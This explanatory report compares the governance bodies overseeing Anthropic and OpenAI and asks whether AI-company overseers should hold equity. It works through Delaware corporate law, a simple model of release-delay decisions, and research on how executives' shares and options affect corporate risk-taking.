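# Overseers of AI companies with and without a financial stake

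## The overseers compared, and what having no financial stake means

Anthropic and OpenAI, which make the Claude and GPT models, each give partial control of the company to a body with a mandate to look after the public as well as investors. At Anthropic, this body is the Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust), whose five trustees elect part of the company's board and, by design, gain almost nothing if the company prospers. At OpenAI, it is the OpenAI Foundation (the Foundation), a nonprofit that appoints the directors of the for-profit company, OpenAI Group, and owned about a quarter of that company when the current structure took effect in October 2025. The earlier nonprofit board, which governed OpenAI up to 2023, had independent directors who owned no part of the business.

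These arrangements differ on whether the people who can stop an AI company should own part of it. The basic argument for keeping shares away from overseers is that an owner who votes to hold back a profitable model makes herself poorer. The opposing argument is that people look after what they own. An overseer with no financial stake may stop the company for weak reasons, or may never learn enough about it to recognize when it should be stopped.

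Much of the disagreement turns on words like "independent" and "disinterested", which have narrower meanings in company law than in ordinary speech.

### Shares, boards and duties

A share is part of the ownership of a company, and normally gives its holder a vote and a claim on the company's money. Equity means shares or rights to shares, so it includes stock options, which let the holder buy shares later at a fixed price, and restricted stock units, which are promises to hand over shares later. All of these rise and fall in value with the company.

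A shareholder can have the power to elect directors without having a financial stake in the company. Most large American companies, including Anthropic, are Delaware corporations, and Delaware Code's *Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers* lets a company's charter give the holders of one class of shares the right to elect particular directors. The Trust holds a single share of this kind, called "Class T". According to an Associated Press report on Boston 25 News, based on papers Anthropic filed in 2026 before offering shares to the public, the Class T share has votes but no economic rights, and the Trust cannot sell it.

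A company's board of directors sets long-term plans and hires and fires the chief executive, who runs the daily business. Shareholders elect the directors, and the holders of a majority of the voting shares can usually remove them, with or without a reason. Directors "need not be stockholders" under the Delaware Code, so a director without equity is not legally unusual.

Directors owe the company and its shareholders a fiduciary duty, which means they must act for them and not for themselves. *The Delaware Way*, the State of Delaware's plain-language guide, divides this duty into loyalty and care. Loyalty rules out both self-dealing and breaking the law to make a profit. Within the law, it requires directors to consider what will produce the best outcome for shareholders. Care requires directors to make decisions on adequate information, and a court will find a breach only if they were grossly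 negligent. Under the business judgment rule, a judge will not second-guess a decision, even one that turned out badly, if most of the directors had no conflict of interest and acted carefully and in good faith.

A board therefore has considerable room to delay a product over a safety worry, but it has to be able to explain the delay as good for the company. When Anthropic announced the Trust in 2023, it argued that every ordinary mechanism of accountability pushes directors towards shareholders' financial interests, because shareholders elect directors, only shareholders can sue them, and companies often pay directors in shares. This arrangement works tolerably well for customers and suppliers, who can bargain for better terms, but the general public has no contract with an AI company and can't bargain over the risks it bears.

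Anthropic and OpenAI Group are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), which are for-profit companies with a stated public purpose in their charters. Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations* requires a PBC's directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and that public purpose. Directors of a conventional company may consider outsiders' interests only where doing so also serves the shareholders.

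A July 2026 ruling, *Drakes Landing*, gives some idea of how much freedom this creates. MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students, was short of cash. A committee of its directors approved a rescue that let two lenders turn their debt into shares at $2.25 each, down from $15.50 in the last funding round. The lenders' holding could rise from about 25% to about 85%. Other shareholders sued, arguing that the committee had not looked hard enough for a better offer. Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026) reports that the Delaware court held that the usual test for a sale of control, whether directors sought the best price, cannot apply to PBC directors. The court then dismissed the case under a safe harbour in the PBC statute, which protects a balancing decision if the directors were disinterested and informed, unless the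 decision was so bad that nobody of sound judgment would have made it.

The dispute was about a loan company's finances, and the court left open whether some stricter review might apply to the sale of a PBC. Still, the safe harbour seems to protect a PBC board that weighs revenue against safety, whichever it chooses, so shareholders would struggle to win a suit over either decision. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that the PBC form permits directors to consider the public but does not make them accountable to the public or give them a reason to consider it. The company presented the Trust as a way to supply what was missing.

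### Owning nothing, being independent and having power

An overseer can own no shares, be independent of the company's managers, or have the power to stop something, and none of these implies the others. A founder who gave away all her stock but stayed on as an executive would still not be independent of management. An outside director with a large shareholding has a financial stake but is independent of management, and usually counts as independent under the law.

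The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) requires most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors. A director does not count as independent if, within the past three years, she was employed by the company or received more than $120,000 in direct pay from it in any twelve months, apart from directors' fees. She is also disqualified if she works for a business whose payments to or from the company exceed $1 million or 2% of that business's revenue, whichever is greater. Because "the concern is independence from management", as the commentary to the rules explains, owning even a significant number of shares does not by itself disqualify a director.

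The reasoning makes sense for the problem the rule addresses. Investors worry that executives will overpay themselves or hide bad news, and that directors who owe their seats to those executives will let them. A director with shares loses money when that happens, so owning shares gives her a motive to object.

Delaware law reaches a similar result by a different test. Its courts ask whether a director is "disinterested", which, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), means having no financial interest in the specific transaction before the board. Lawmakers rewrote the relevant section in 2025. According to the summary in Haynes Boone's *Delaware's Corporate Law Reform*, a benefit that goes to the stockholders generally does not count as a material interest that creates a conflict. A rising share price is such a benefit. So if a board is deciding whether to release a risky but lucrative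 model, a director who would make a fortune along with all the other shareholders has no conflict under this definition.

For listed companies the two sets of rules now reinforce each other. Once a board has found that a director meets the exchange's independence test, Delaware courts presume that the director is disinterested in any transaction to which she is not a party, and a plaintiff needs "substantial and particularized facts" to overcome the presumption. A court first applied this in June 2026, in a case about an equity grant to a company's founder. The plaintiff pointed to board seats and investments that the directors shared with the founder, and to other business ties. Simmerman, Sorrels and Cramer (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Interprets New Section 144*, report that the judge did not find these material enough. (Simmerman is one of the lawyers who helped Anthropic to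 design the Trust.)

Under the PBC chapter of the Delaware Code, owning the company's stock does not alone create a conflict of interest for a director making a balancing decision, unless it would do so in a conventional company. This ordinary rule applies even though PBC directors have to weigh shareholders' interests against everybody else's, and a director who owns stock is one of those shareholders. The practical reason is that the safe harbour covers only disinterested decisions, and if shares counted as an interest, it would protect hardly any board that pays its members in stock. As a result, an outsider can learn very little about directors' financial incentives from knowing that the law treats them as disinterested.

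Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, is the lead independent director on Anthropic's board and has a financial stake in the company. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that he holds 9,410 shares as restricted stock units, a trivial number next to the roughly 240 million that each of the seven founders holds. A charitable fund he established has also expressed a non-binding interest in buying up to $300 million of stock in the public offering. None of this is improper or makes him less independent by the exchange's definition. But he isn't financially disinterested by the definition Anthropic uses for its trustees, which is having no direct gain or loss from the company's results in general, not just from one transaction.

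The trustees cannot dismiss Anthropic's chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. They can only choose and remove directors, who can dismiss the chief executive. The Trust has no financial stake in Anthropic, but its influence over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, which frees the company from having to fill its nominating committee with independent directors. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic is using the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, who has a very large stake, on that committee.

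### Personal and institutional stakes

A personal stake is equity that the overseer owns, while an institutional stake is equity held by the body they sit on. A director of the OpenAI Foundation may own no OpenAI shares and still be responsible for a nonprofit whose wealth consists largely of them.

Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that the Foundation's equity was worth about $130 billion in October 2025, and that the Foundation would receive more if the company reached a valuation milestone. He added that the stake is worth more as OpenAI succeeds as a company, and that the Foundation will spend the money on philanthropy, beginning with a $25 billion commitment to health and to making society resilient to AI.

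The Foundation's stake probably influences a director's judgment less than personal shares would, since she can't spend the money on herself. But people who run charities care a great deal about what their charities can do. If halting a model cut the stake's value by a tenth, the Foundation would be $13 billion poorer on the 2025 figure, which is over half of its initial commitment, and its directors could picture the medical research that the money would have paid for. A conscientious person might feel that loss more keenly than a loss to her own savings. On the other hand, the same directors have an institutional reason to want OpenAI well run, and a stake that funds work on AI risks is not obviously corrupting.

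The Trust has little or no stake of either kind. The filing that Boston 25 News quotes describes arrangements "designed to minimize" the exposure of the Trust and its trustees to Anthropic's financial performance, so some exposure may remain.

| Body | Who owns shares | Whom it appoints | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's nonprofit board, to 2023 | Not the independent directors | Its own members and the chief executive | On paper, any company decision |
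| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Not the trustees; the Trust has one share without economic rights | Three of seven directors; a fourth with a board committee's consent | Nothing directly; it can replace directors |
| OpenAI Foundation | The Foundation, about a quarter in October 2025 | OpenAI Group's directors | Model releases, through its safety committee |

### Five tests for an overseer

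The table shows why knowing who owns shares is not enough to decide which design is better. The board with the fewest financial ties to OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he returned within days. Financial interest is one of five things to examine in an overseer.

An overseer is free from financial pull if they have no personal or institutional stake and no indirect ties, meaning money that reaches them through an employer, a funder, a family member, another investment or an expected donation. Stock exchange rules are lenient about some indirect ties. For example, when a director works for a charity, the NYSE does not treat the company's gifts to that charity as disqualifying payments, though the company must disclose large gifts if an independent director is an executive officer of the charity.

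Freedom from non-financial influence depends on who picked the overseer, who can refuse to reappoint her, and whose opinions she hears all day. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees after a year-long search, and under the 2023 design the trustees then elect their own successors to one-year terms. An overseer who owns no shares could still absorb the views of the people around her. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that people inside the Silicon Valley "bubble" sincerely believe their work is good for humanity, and that a person immersed in it might not even ask the right questions.

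Overseers also need information, because they can't object to a danger they haven't heard of. The company's staff hold nearly all the information about an unreleased model. The Delaware Code protects directors who rely in good faith on what officers and employees tell them. The State of Delaware adds that directors should read such material critically, but that is hard in a technical field without their own staff. Trustees have less direct access to information than directors, because they don't sit on the board that receives the reports. The Class T share entitles the Trust to notice of certain actions that could significantly alter the company, which is useful but falls far short of seeing safety test results.

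An overseer's power to act depends formally on what the documents let her do, and practically on whether she could use that power in time and whether somebody else could undo it. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, expressed scepticism to the Associated Press about the Trust's power. He said that trustees who disagree with a decision have to go to the trouble of removing directors, and may not be able to remove a majority. Large majorities of Anthropic's shareholders can also change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

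Answerability is the hardest of the five to reconcile with the rest, because an overseer whom nobody can remove or sue is free of influence but may also be lazy, mistaken or reckless without consequence. PBC law offers little help. Under the Delaware Code, directors owe no duty to members of the public on account of the public benefit, and only shareholders can enforce the balancing requirement. To sue, they must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that Reuters reported for Anthropic's offering, $2 million is little more than a millionth of the company, so many investors would qualify. The Trust apparently could not sue, because its one share is far less than 2% of the total and has no market price, so it would have to rely on its power to replace directors. The Foundation owns a quarter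 of OpenAI Group, well above the threshold.

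## How owning shares can change a safety decision

Suppose that an AI company has a new model ready to sell, and an overseer has to decide whether to hold it back for several months of further safety tests. She can treat the decision as a sum of gains and losses, and choose to delay if

s(pF − dV) + w(pH − B) > 0

The first bracket is about the company's money. V is the company's value, and d is the share of it that the company would lose by waiting, perhaps because customers go to a rival, so dV is the cost of the delay. F is what the company would lose in a serious accident, and p is the chance of an accident that the delay would prevent, so pF is the loss the company avoids on average by waiting. The overseer's stake, s, is the fraction of the company that she or her institution owns.

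In the second bracket, H is the harm an accident would do to people outside the company, and B is the benefit they miss while they wait for the model, such as faster medical research. The weight w is how much the overseer cares about a dollar gained or lost by the public, compared with a dollar of her own or her institution's.

Only accidents that the delay would prevent count towards p. If a rival is about to release an equally dangerous model, p could be close to zero even though the danger is great. Fried and Reiter (2026) raise this problem in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* for any arrangement that puts overseers in only one or two companies, because other companies will rush to take the profitable opportunities that the overseen companies give up.

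### The Foundation's stake in figures

According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI Group was worth $130 billion in October 2025, so the whole company was worth about $500 billion. The other numbers are assumptions: a delay would cost the company 5% of its value, and an accident would leave it worthless, so F is also $500 billion.

The delay then costs the company $25 billion, of which the Foundation's share is $6.5 billion. If p is 1%, waiting saves the company $5 billion on average, of which the Foundation's share is $1.3 billion. Waiting would therefore leave the Foundation $5.2 billion worse off, and on financial grounds alone it should release the model unless p is above 5%.

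The 5% threshold does not depend on the size of the stake, because s multiplies both the cost and the saving. A director with $10,000 of shares would also make money from the release until p passed 5%. The size of the stake matters only once the public terms are included, because it determines how heavily the director's financial interest weighs against them.

For the public terms, assume that an accident would do $5 trillion of harm to outsiders and that the delay would cost them $10 billion in postponed benefits. At p = 1%, delaying is worth $40 billion to the public on average. An overseer with no stake considers only these terms, and delays whenever p is above 0.2%. The table shows the value of p above which an overseer would delay, for different values of w.

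| Weight on the public (w) | No stake | 26% stake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| 0.01 | 0.2% | 3.7% |
| 0 | No preference | 5% |

The Foundation exists to spend its money on the public, so one of its directors might think that a dollar in its accounts does about as much good as avoiding a dollar of harm. Her w would be 1, and the stake would hardly change her decision. But people who run charities often believe that their grants do much more good than ordinary spending. A director who thought the Foundation's dollars did ten times as much good would have a w of 0.1, and would accept a 1% chance of a $5 trillion accident even if she were completely unselfish.

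With personal shares, the sums are much smaller. A director who owned $5 million of the company would expect to lose $200,000 by waiting at p = 1%, while the public would gain $40 billion. Few people would knowingly choose the $200,000. By this calculation, a modest shareholding should make almost no difference to the decision.

The economists Hart and Zingales (2017) came across the same difficulty in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*. In their model, shareholders vote on whether a company should choose a clean action or a more profitable dirty one, and each of them puts some weight on the damage. Hart and Zingales multiply the damage by the voter's shareholding, because otherwise it would outweigh a small shareholder's portion of the profit. As a result, the size of a shareholder's holding doesn't affect her vote. Whether she owns a thousandth of the company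 or half of it, she votes for the clean action if her weight on the damage is greater than the extra profit divided by the damage. Someone with no shares has no reason in this model to prefer either action.

If overseers feel responsible for harm only in proportion to their shares, giving them fewer shares doesn't change their decisions, and giving them none makes them indifferent. But an overseer seems less likely than an ordinary shareholder to think this way, because she has a mandate to consider all the harm and may well cast the deciding vote.

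A small stake could still affect her estimate of p, the chance of an accident. Estimating that chance for an untested kind of model takes judgment, and an overseer who profits from the release may find it easy to believe that it is 0.1% rather than 1%. She may also prefer not to ask about the risk. Hart and Zingales note that people sometimes avoid learning about a harm so that they can make a selfish choice, although they think this is harder for someone who has to vote on the matter.

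### When the accident would fall on other people

Owning shares gives an overseer a financial reason to be cautious when the company itself would bear the cost of an accident and a delay would cost it little. For example, a shareholder has good reason to worry about a product that leaks its customers' secrets, because those customers will leave and may sue. If waiting cost OpenAI 0.5% of its value instead of 5%, the Foundation would gain financially from a delay whenever the chance of an accident that wiped out the company's value was above 0.5%.

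However, shareholders have limited liability, which means they can lose no more than their shares are worth. In the example, the accident does $5 trillion of harm, but the company can lose at most $500 billion. If the harm were twice as large, F would be the same, so the owners would have no extra financial reason to prevent it.

Lawyers call someone who cannot pay for all the harm they cause "judgment proof". *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed that a person with $30,000 will treat an accident that would make him liable for $100,000 exactly like one that would make him liable for $30,000. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million of assets, which might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses because the utility could never pay more than $100 million. The utility might also spend too little on making the plant safe.

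The problem is less severe under a negligence rule than under strict liability. Under strict liability, an injurer pays for any accident it causes, however careful it was. Shavell found that the care it takes then depends on its assets, and that if its assets are small enough it takes no care. Under a negligence rule, an injurer pays only if it was careless, so taking proper care can be worthwhile even for a company that couldn't pay for the whole accident. But for AI companies, the rule works only if courts can say what proper care is, which is hard when the testing methods are new.

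Insurance doesn't solve the problem on its own, because companies with few assets have little reason to buy it. If the person with $30,000 insured himself for $100,000, seven-tenths of his premium would cover losses he would never have had to pay. Governments can make insurance compulsory or demand a minimum level of assets. According to *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005), compulsory insurance tends to improve safety when insurers can see how careful their customers are. When they can't, insurance can make people more careless. Shavell's earlier paper gives the example of an insurer that can't tell how well a utility trains its operators.

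*When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* reports that injurers who cannot pay for all the harm they cause can, under certain conditions, take too much precaution. This can happen when precaution makes accidents less likely, but never when it only makes them less severe. An AI company would need to worry about both the likelihood and the severity of accidents, and an accident that does ten times as much harm as the company is worth seems much closer to Shavell's nuclear plant example.

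The usual defence of running companies for their shareholders assumes that this problem is small. Armour and Gordon (2012), in *Corporate Governance and Systemic Externalities*, list three conditions for a high share price to be good for society. The stock market must process information well, investors must be able to spread their risks, and law and regulation must make the company pay its social costs. The last condition fails when an accident costs more than the company can pay.

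*Systemic Harms and Shareholder Value* applies this reasoning to the banks whose failures caused the financial crisis, and adds that the damage these banks did to the wider economy also hurt most of their shareholders. An investor who owns a little of every large company would lose money on her other holdings if an AI accident damaged the economy, so some of H is a private loss for her. The Foundation has much less of this protection against bad incentives because its wealth is concentrated in OpenAI.

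### Why options and warrants reward risk

An option to buy a share for $100 pays its holder the amount by which the share price exceeds $100, and nothing if the price is lower. Suppose a company's shares are now worth $100. If the company delays releasing a model, they will certainly rise to $110. If it releases the model now, they are equally likely to rise to $180 or fall after an accident.

| Decision | Share price afterwards | Average value of a share | Average value of an option |
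|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | $110 | $110 | $10 |
| Release, with a bad accident possible | $180 or $20 | $100 | $40 |
| Release, with a ruinous accident possible | $180 or $0 | $90 | $40 |

Someone who owns shares does better on average with the delay, but someone who owns options does four times better with the release. The option holder also loses no more from a ruinous accident than from a bad one, because her option is worthless either way. *Short-Changing Compliance* (Armour, Gordon and Min, 2018) concludes that a manager paid purely in options gets no benefit from precautions that limit the company's losses in bad times. Restricted stock units, like those Reed Hastings holds at Anthropic, are like shares in this respect, because their value keeps falling with the share price.

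A warrant works like an option, except that the company itself issues it. The Foundation has one, which pays out if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. If a share started at $100, a warrant like this might pay whatever the share was worth above $1,000. A safe plan that took the price to $900 would pay the holder nothing. A gamble with a one in ten chance of taking the price to $2,000, and otherwise making the share worthless, would pay $100 on average. Somebody who owned only the warrant would take the gamble, even though the average value of a share would be $200 instead of $900. Somebody who also owned a share would choose the safe plan, because her holdings would be worth $900 under it and an average of $300 under the gamble. So the Foundation's warrant could tip a close decision towards risk, but its shares would still give it a strong reason to avoid a reckless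 gamble.

Plain shares can also behave like options if somebody else bears the worst losses. Jensen and Meckling (1976) observed that nobody would lend $100 million to a firm whose owner had put in only $10,000. The owner would be tempted to try projects with enormous payoffs and little chance of success, because he would keep most of the gains and his lenders would bear most of the losses.

Lenders who expect this can charge more interest or write restrictions into the loan, so the owner pays for his own bad incentives. The public is in a similar position when an AI accident causes more damage than the company can pay for, but it has no loan agreement that could restrict the company.

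### The case for giving overseers shares

The main worry about overseers without shares is that they won't make the effort. The formula treats p as known, but a real overseer has to find it out by reading long technical documents and questioning people who know more than she does. If she has no stake and cares little about the public, the formula gives her no reason to do that work.

Armour and colleagues describe how company directors used to receive a fixed fee, with a median of $2,000 a year in 1962, and how critics came to think that fixed pay made boards passive. From the mid-1990s, companies increasingly paid directors in shares, and by 2018 most of a director's pay at an American public company came in shares. In *The Modern Industrial Revolution, Exit, And The Failure Of Internal Control Systems* (1994), the economist Michael Jensen urged public companies to consider giving managers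 significant equity stakes and recruiting active investors as partners in the business.

An overseer without shares might also give too little weight to the cost of a delay. In the worked example, she delays whenever p is above 0.2%. But investors are part of society too, and if their gains and losses count in full, a delay is worthwhile only when p is above about 0.6%. At p = 0.3%, waiting would bring the public $5 billion on average and cost the company $23.5 billion. This comparison overstates her mistake, because some of what the company loses by waiting goes to its rivals, so society doesn't lose it. Even so, an overseer who loses no money from a delay could easily be too cautious, especially since people will blame her for an accident but probably not for a medicine that arrived six months late.

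Fried and Reiter argue that overseers may do too much as well as too little if investors can't replace them and no incentives tie them to their mission. They give the example of the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to let a board of independent directors protect the brand's social mission. In 2021, against Unilever's wishes, the board announced that it would not renew the licence of the company selling its ice cream in Israel. Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value in the dispute that followed, and in 2022 it gave the Israeli company everything it needed to sell the ice cream permanently. The directors had harmed investors and brought about the opposite of what the board intended.

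Fried and Reiter regard OpenAI's old board as a second example. They acknowledge that two cases are not many, and Fried has been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes. The Ben & Jerry's case is also a weak argument for giving directors shares. Owning Unilever stock would probably have made the directors more careful about provoking Unilever, but it would not have made them better at judging what the social mission required.

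Someone who will own part of a company for decades also has reason to care about dangers that a manager chasing this year's bonus might ignore, because she would lose money if the company had an accident in ten years' time. OpenAI makes a version of this argument for the Foundation, saying that the Foundation's stake and warrant link its resources to the company's long-term value. This seems to be an advantage of an institutional stake over a personal one, as long as the institution doesn't plan to sell soon.

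### The case for keeping shares away from them

Most individuals sell their shares. Armour and colleagues consider a chief executive who will sell hers after six years, at a company with a 5% chance each year of being investigated for misconduct. The chance of an investigation before she sells is about a quarter, compared with more than 60% over twenty years. Money spent on preventing misconduct therefore benefits later shareholders more than it benefits her.

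The stock market often doesn't reward prevention immediately, because investors can't see how much of it a company needs. In one of Armour and colleagues' examples, a risky firm could spend $600,000 on an effective compliance programme and save $2.5 million in expected penalties. But investors would see from the spending that the firm was risky, and its share price would fall. Managers paid in shares may prefer to copy a safer firm's $200,000 programme, even though it is useless for their own firm. An AI company that delays a model over safety fears faces a similar difficulty, because investors learn from the announcement that it has built something dangerous.

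Directors are supposed to correct such mistakes by managers. *Taking Compliance Seriously*, the published version of the same research, argues that paying directors in shares encourages them to oversee business decisions more vigorously but weakens their oversight of whether the company obeys the law. This is a serious problem for the argument from effort, because although shares may well make an overseer work harder, they give her a reason to work on whatever raises the share price. She could put all that effort into releasing models faster.

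Glaeser and Shleifer (2001) argue in *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs* that a founder might choose to set up a nonprofit, which stops her from pocketing the profits, because customers will trust her more. For example, parents who pay a nursery in advance can't prove in court that the teaching was poor, so an owner could hire cheaper teachers and keep the difference. If the nursery is a nonprofit, she can spend the difference only on perks such as a nicer office or a shorter working day, which are worth less to her than cash.

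In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, both for-profit and nonprofit founders suffer a nonfinancial loss when they cut quality, because their reputation is damaged or they feel bad about it. Each keeps cutting until the next saving is worth less to her than the loss it would cause. The nonprofit founder stops sooner because she values the savings less. For example, if costs rise with the square of quality and she values perks at half their cash price, her nursery will be twice as good as a for-profit founder's. As a real example of quality cuts that customers can't check, they cite evidence that for-profit nursing homes used more sedatives, a cheap way to keep patients calm, than nonprofit ones.

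As with teaching and nursing, outsiders can't easily check how well an AI company has done its safety testing, and a contract or law can't specify everything the testing should include. An overseer with no shares has nothing to gain from cutting the testing short, while the Foundation's directors would gain only money for their charity.

In the nonprofit model, a founder who cares about neither quality nor her reputation will cut quality as far as possible, whether her firm is nonprofit or for-profit. Similarly, removing an overseer's financial stake helps only if the person already cares about something besides money, so the choice of person is very important. Not offering shares may help a little with that choice. Glaeser and Shleifer suggest that people who care more about quality are more willing to choose nonprofit status, and a seat with no financial upside should similarly put off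 people who mainly want to get rich, though not those who want prestige or a quiet life.

The objection that overseers without shares may be idle or too cautious has some force. But a company can deal with idleness more directly than by giving them shares. It can pay a good fixed fee, demand a lot of time and hire expert staff to help. Excessive caution is harder to fix, because even an overseer whose mandate requires her to count the benefits of release won't profit from them herself.

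*Taking Compliance Seriously* proposes a compromise in which directors who own shares would hand back a proportionate part of their stock pay if the company broke the law. They would then lose more than they would from the fall in the share price alone, but never more than the stock pay itself. That limit is meant to stop boards from spending too much on prevention. A similar rule for AI companies could cover serious accidents as well as lawbreaking. It would add little incentive to prevent an accident large enough to ruin the company, because the shares would be worthless anyway.

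## Evidence on shareholding and risk-taking by executives and directors

Economists and management researchers have studied how the equity that executives and directors hold relates to the risks their companies take. Most of the studies are about chief executives, and some are about outside directors. The results are clearer for options than for shares. Most of them concern risks to the share price, which matter less to the public than the risk that a product hurts somebody.

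Researchers usually describe an executive's holdings with two numbers, delta and vega. Delta is how much she gains, in dollars, when the share price rises by 1%. Vega is how much she gains when the share price becomes more volatile by one percentage point, for example when the standard deviation of its annual returns goes from 40% to 41%. Someone with $10 million of plain shares has a delta of $100,000 and, in most of these studies, a vega of zero. Options have a delta too, but they also have a positive vega, because their holder gains from big rises and escapes some of the falls.

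However, options don't always encourage risk-taking. If a share trades at $150, exercising an option to buy it for $100 would yield $50. If the price fell to $100, a shareholder would lose a third of her money, but the option holder would get nothing from exercising. An executive with most of her wealth in options like these might become more careful. Shue and Townsend (2013), in *Swinging for the Fences*, call this the exposure effect and argue that theory alone can't show whether it outweighs the attraction of volatility.

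### Companies choose pay to suit their risks

In *Managerial incentives and risk-taking* (2006), Coles, Daniel and Naveen found that companies spent relatively more on research and development and less on property and equipment when their chief executive's wealth rose more with the volatility of the company's stock (a higher "vega"). These companies also had fewer lines of business and borrowed more.

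But a company with risky prospects may pay in options because its managers would otherwise be too cautious to pursue them. Coles and colleagues found in their own data that riskier policies generally led to pay with a higher vega and a lower delta, and they tried to allow for this by estimating the effect of pay on policy and of policy on pay together. Gormley, Matsa and Milbourn (2013), in *CEO Compensation and Corporate Risk*, object that this works only if the riskiness of a company's business environment has no effect on the projects it chooses.

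People also choose jobs that suit them. In a later study, *Managerial Attributes, Incentives, and Performance*, Coles and a co-author report that lasting differences between individual managers account for 73% of the explained variation in delta and 60% of that in vega. They interpret the differences in vega as a sign of how much each manager dislikes risk. If they are right, a bold chief executive might run a risky company and hold a lot of options without the options having caused the risk-taking.

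Shue and Townsend show that a simple comparison of option pay and dividends can mislead. Most executive options lose value when the company pays a dividend, so executives with more options should want smaller dividends. Yet in a simple comparison, more options are associated with larger dividends. When Shue and Townsend isolated changes in option pay unrelated to the company's plans, they found that more options led to smaller dividends.

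### When companies cut back on options

Until 2005, most American companies could grant options without reporting any cost, because they recorded the cost as the share price minus the price at which the executive could buy, and they usually set the two equal on the day of the grant. A new accounting rule, FAS 123R, then required companies to report an estimate of what the options were worth. This made options less attractive to companies for a reason unrelated to risk, so researchers could test whether companies became more cautious when their executives received fewer options.

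*Stock Options and Managerial Incentives for Risk Taking* (Hayes, Lemmon and Qiu, 2012) estimated that options' share of chief executives' pay fell by about 17 percentage points. Companies gave more bonuses, restricted stock and long-term incentive awards instead, so delta changed only modestly while vega fell significantly. If vega drives risk-taking, these companies should have become safer, but the paper found little evidence of this in their investment, financing or overall risk.

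Carline, Pryshchepa and Wang (2023), in *CEO Compensation Incentives and Playing It Safe*, studied the same rule and reached the opposite conclusion. Like Hayes and colleagues, they treated the companies with the largest option costs before the rule as the ones it affected most. But because a company's share price moves with the whole market, whatever its managers do, Carline and colleagues looked at the mix of businesses each company owned. They estimated the risk of each business from the share returns of companies that operated only in that business. By this measure, the companies with the largest option costs reduced their risk by about 8% relative to the others, as their managers opened safer lines of business and closed riskier ones.

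Carline and colleagues consider this caution a fault, because the safer businesses had poorer growth prospects and shareholders lost out. Someone worried about harm to the public might welcome it, but only if the businesses managers closed were dangerous as well as financially risky.

*The Causal Effect of Option Pay on Corporate Risk Management* reports a similar response in the oil and gas industry. After the rule change, companies that had paid their chief executives in options greatly increased their hedging, which protects a company against price swings. Similar companies that had not used options, or had already chosen to report their cost, did not increase their hedging as much.

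The rule was an imperfect experiment. Gormley and colleagues point out that people had debated it for years, and that more than a hundred companies had begun reporting the cost of options voluntarily as early as 2002. Shue and Townsend add that companies were rapidly increasing their use of performance-vesting shares, which work much like options and so may have preserved some of the old incentive. Fewer options probably made some companies more cautious, but the effect seems small enough that whether it shows up depends on how risk is measured.

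### Option grants that rise on schedule

Shue and Townsend found changes in option pay that depend less on what a company expects. Many companies fix the dollar value of an executive's yearly option grant for several years, then raise it when a new cycle begins. An executive whose cycles started in 1990 and 1992 would probably get her next increases in 1994 and 1996. These predicted dates depend only on her earlier cycles, so the company's current appetite for risk can't have influenced them.

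They also compared plans that give executives the same number of options each year with plans that give them options of the same total value each year. When the whole stock market rises, new options under the first kind of plan are worth more and those under the second aren't, although the executives didn't cause the rise.

Using these two methods on American companies between 1983 and 2010, Shue and Townsend estimated that a 10% increase in the value of new options makes a company's share price 3% to 6% more volatile. Annual volatility of 40%, for example, would rise to between 41.2% and 42.4%. The effect was larger in finance and high technology, where they suggest executives may have more ways to change risk.

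This is good evidence that options cause executives to take risks. But most of the extra volatility came from borrowing. Debt makes shares more volatile even if the company's products stay the same, because lenders have to be paid first. The results for investment were weaker, and Shue and Townsend warn that accounts don't show whether extra investment went into riskier projects.

### When a chemical turns out to cause cancer

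Gormley and colleagues studied companies that suddenly became riskier through no decision of their own. The American government occasionally adds a chemical that companies have been using for years to its *Report on Carcinogens*. Companies whose workers have handled the chemical then face possible lawsuits and new regulation. A typical liability was around 5% of the company's assets, enough to make financial distress about 30 times as likely for the median company.

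The study compared 143 companies in exposed industries with 341 unexposed companies over the three years before and after each listing. The executives had received their shares and options before the news came out, so the new danger could not have influenced their holdings.

The share prices of exposed companies became more volatile, with the variance of returns rising by about 0.10 from a typical level of 0.23. The rise was about 0.15 at companies whose chief executives had a vega one standard deviation above average. These executives did less to offset the danger. They cut research spending less, built up less cash, and were 2.5 percentage points less likely each year to buy a business in an unrelated industry.

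Delta had the opposite association. Chief executives with a higher delta, who had more to lose from a falling share price, reduced borrowing by more and built up more cash. The borrowing result was less reliable for both measures, but the pattern fits the argument that plain shares encourage caution when a danger threatens the company itself.

However, none of these precautions would have protected a worker from cancer. When a company responds to a carcinogen by saving cash and buying an unrelated business, it reduces the financial risk to its investors, or at least to its managers. Gormley and colleagues cite earlier evidence that such acquisitions reduced shareholder value and that managers seemed to make them to protect their own wealth.

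Chief executives of exposed companies also protected themselves by cashing in options. In the year of a listing, they exercised about $2 million more in options than chief executives of similar unexposed companies. At the same time, the exposed companies' boards reduced the delta and vega of new pay awards. An AI overseer who can sell her shares could likewise respond to an alarming safety report by selling them, if insider trading law allowed it. Her shareholding would then give her less reason to address the danger.

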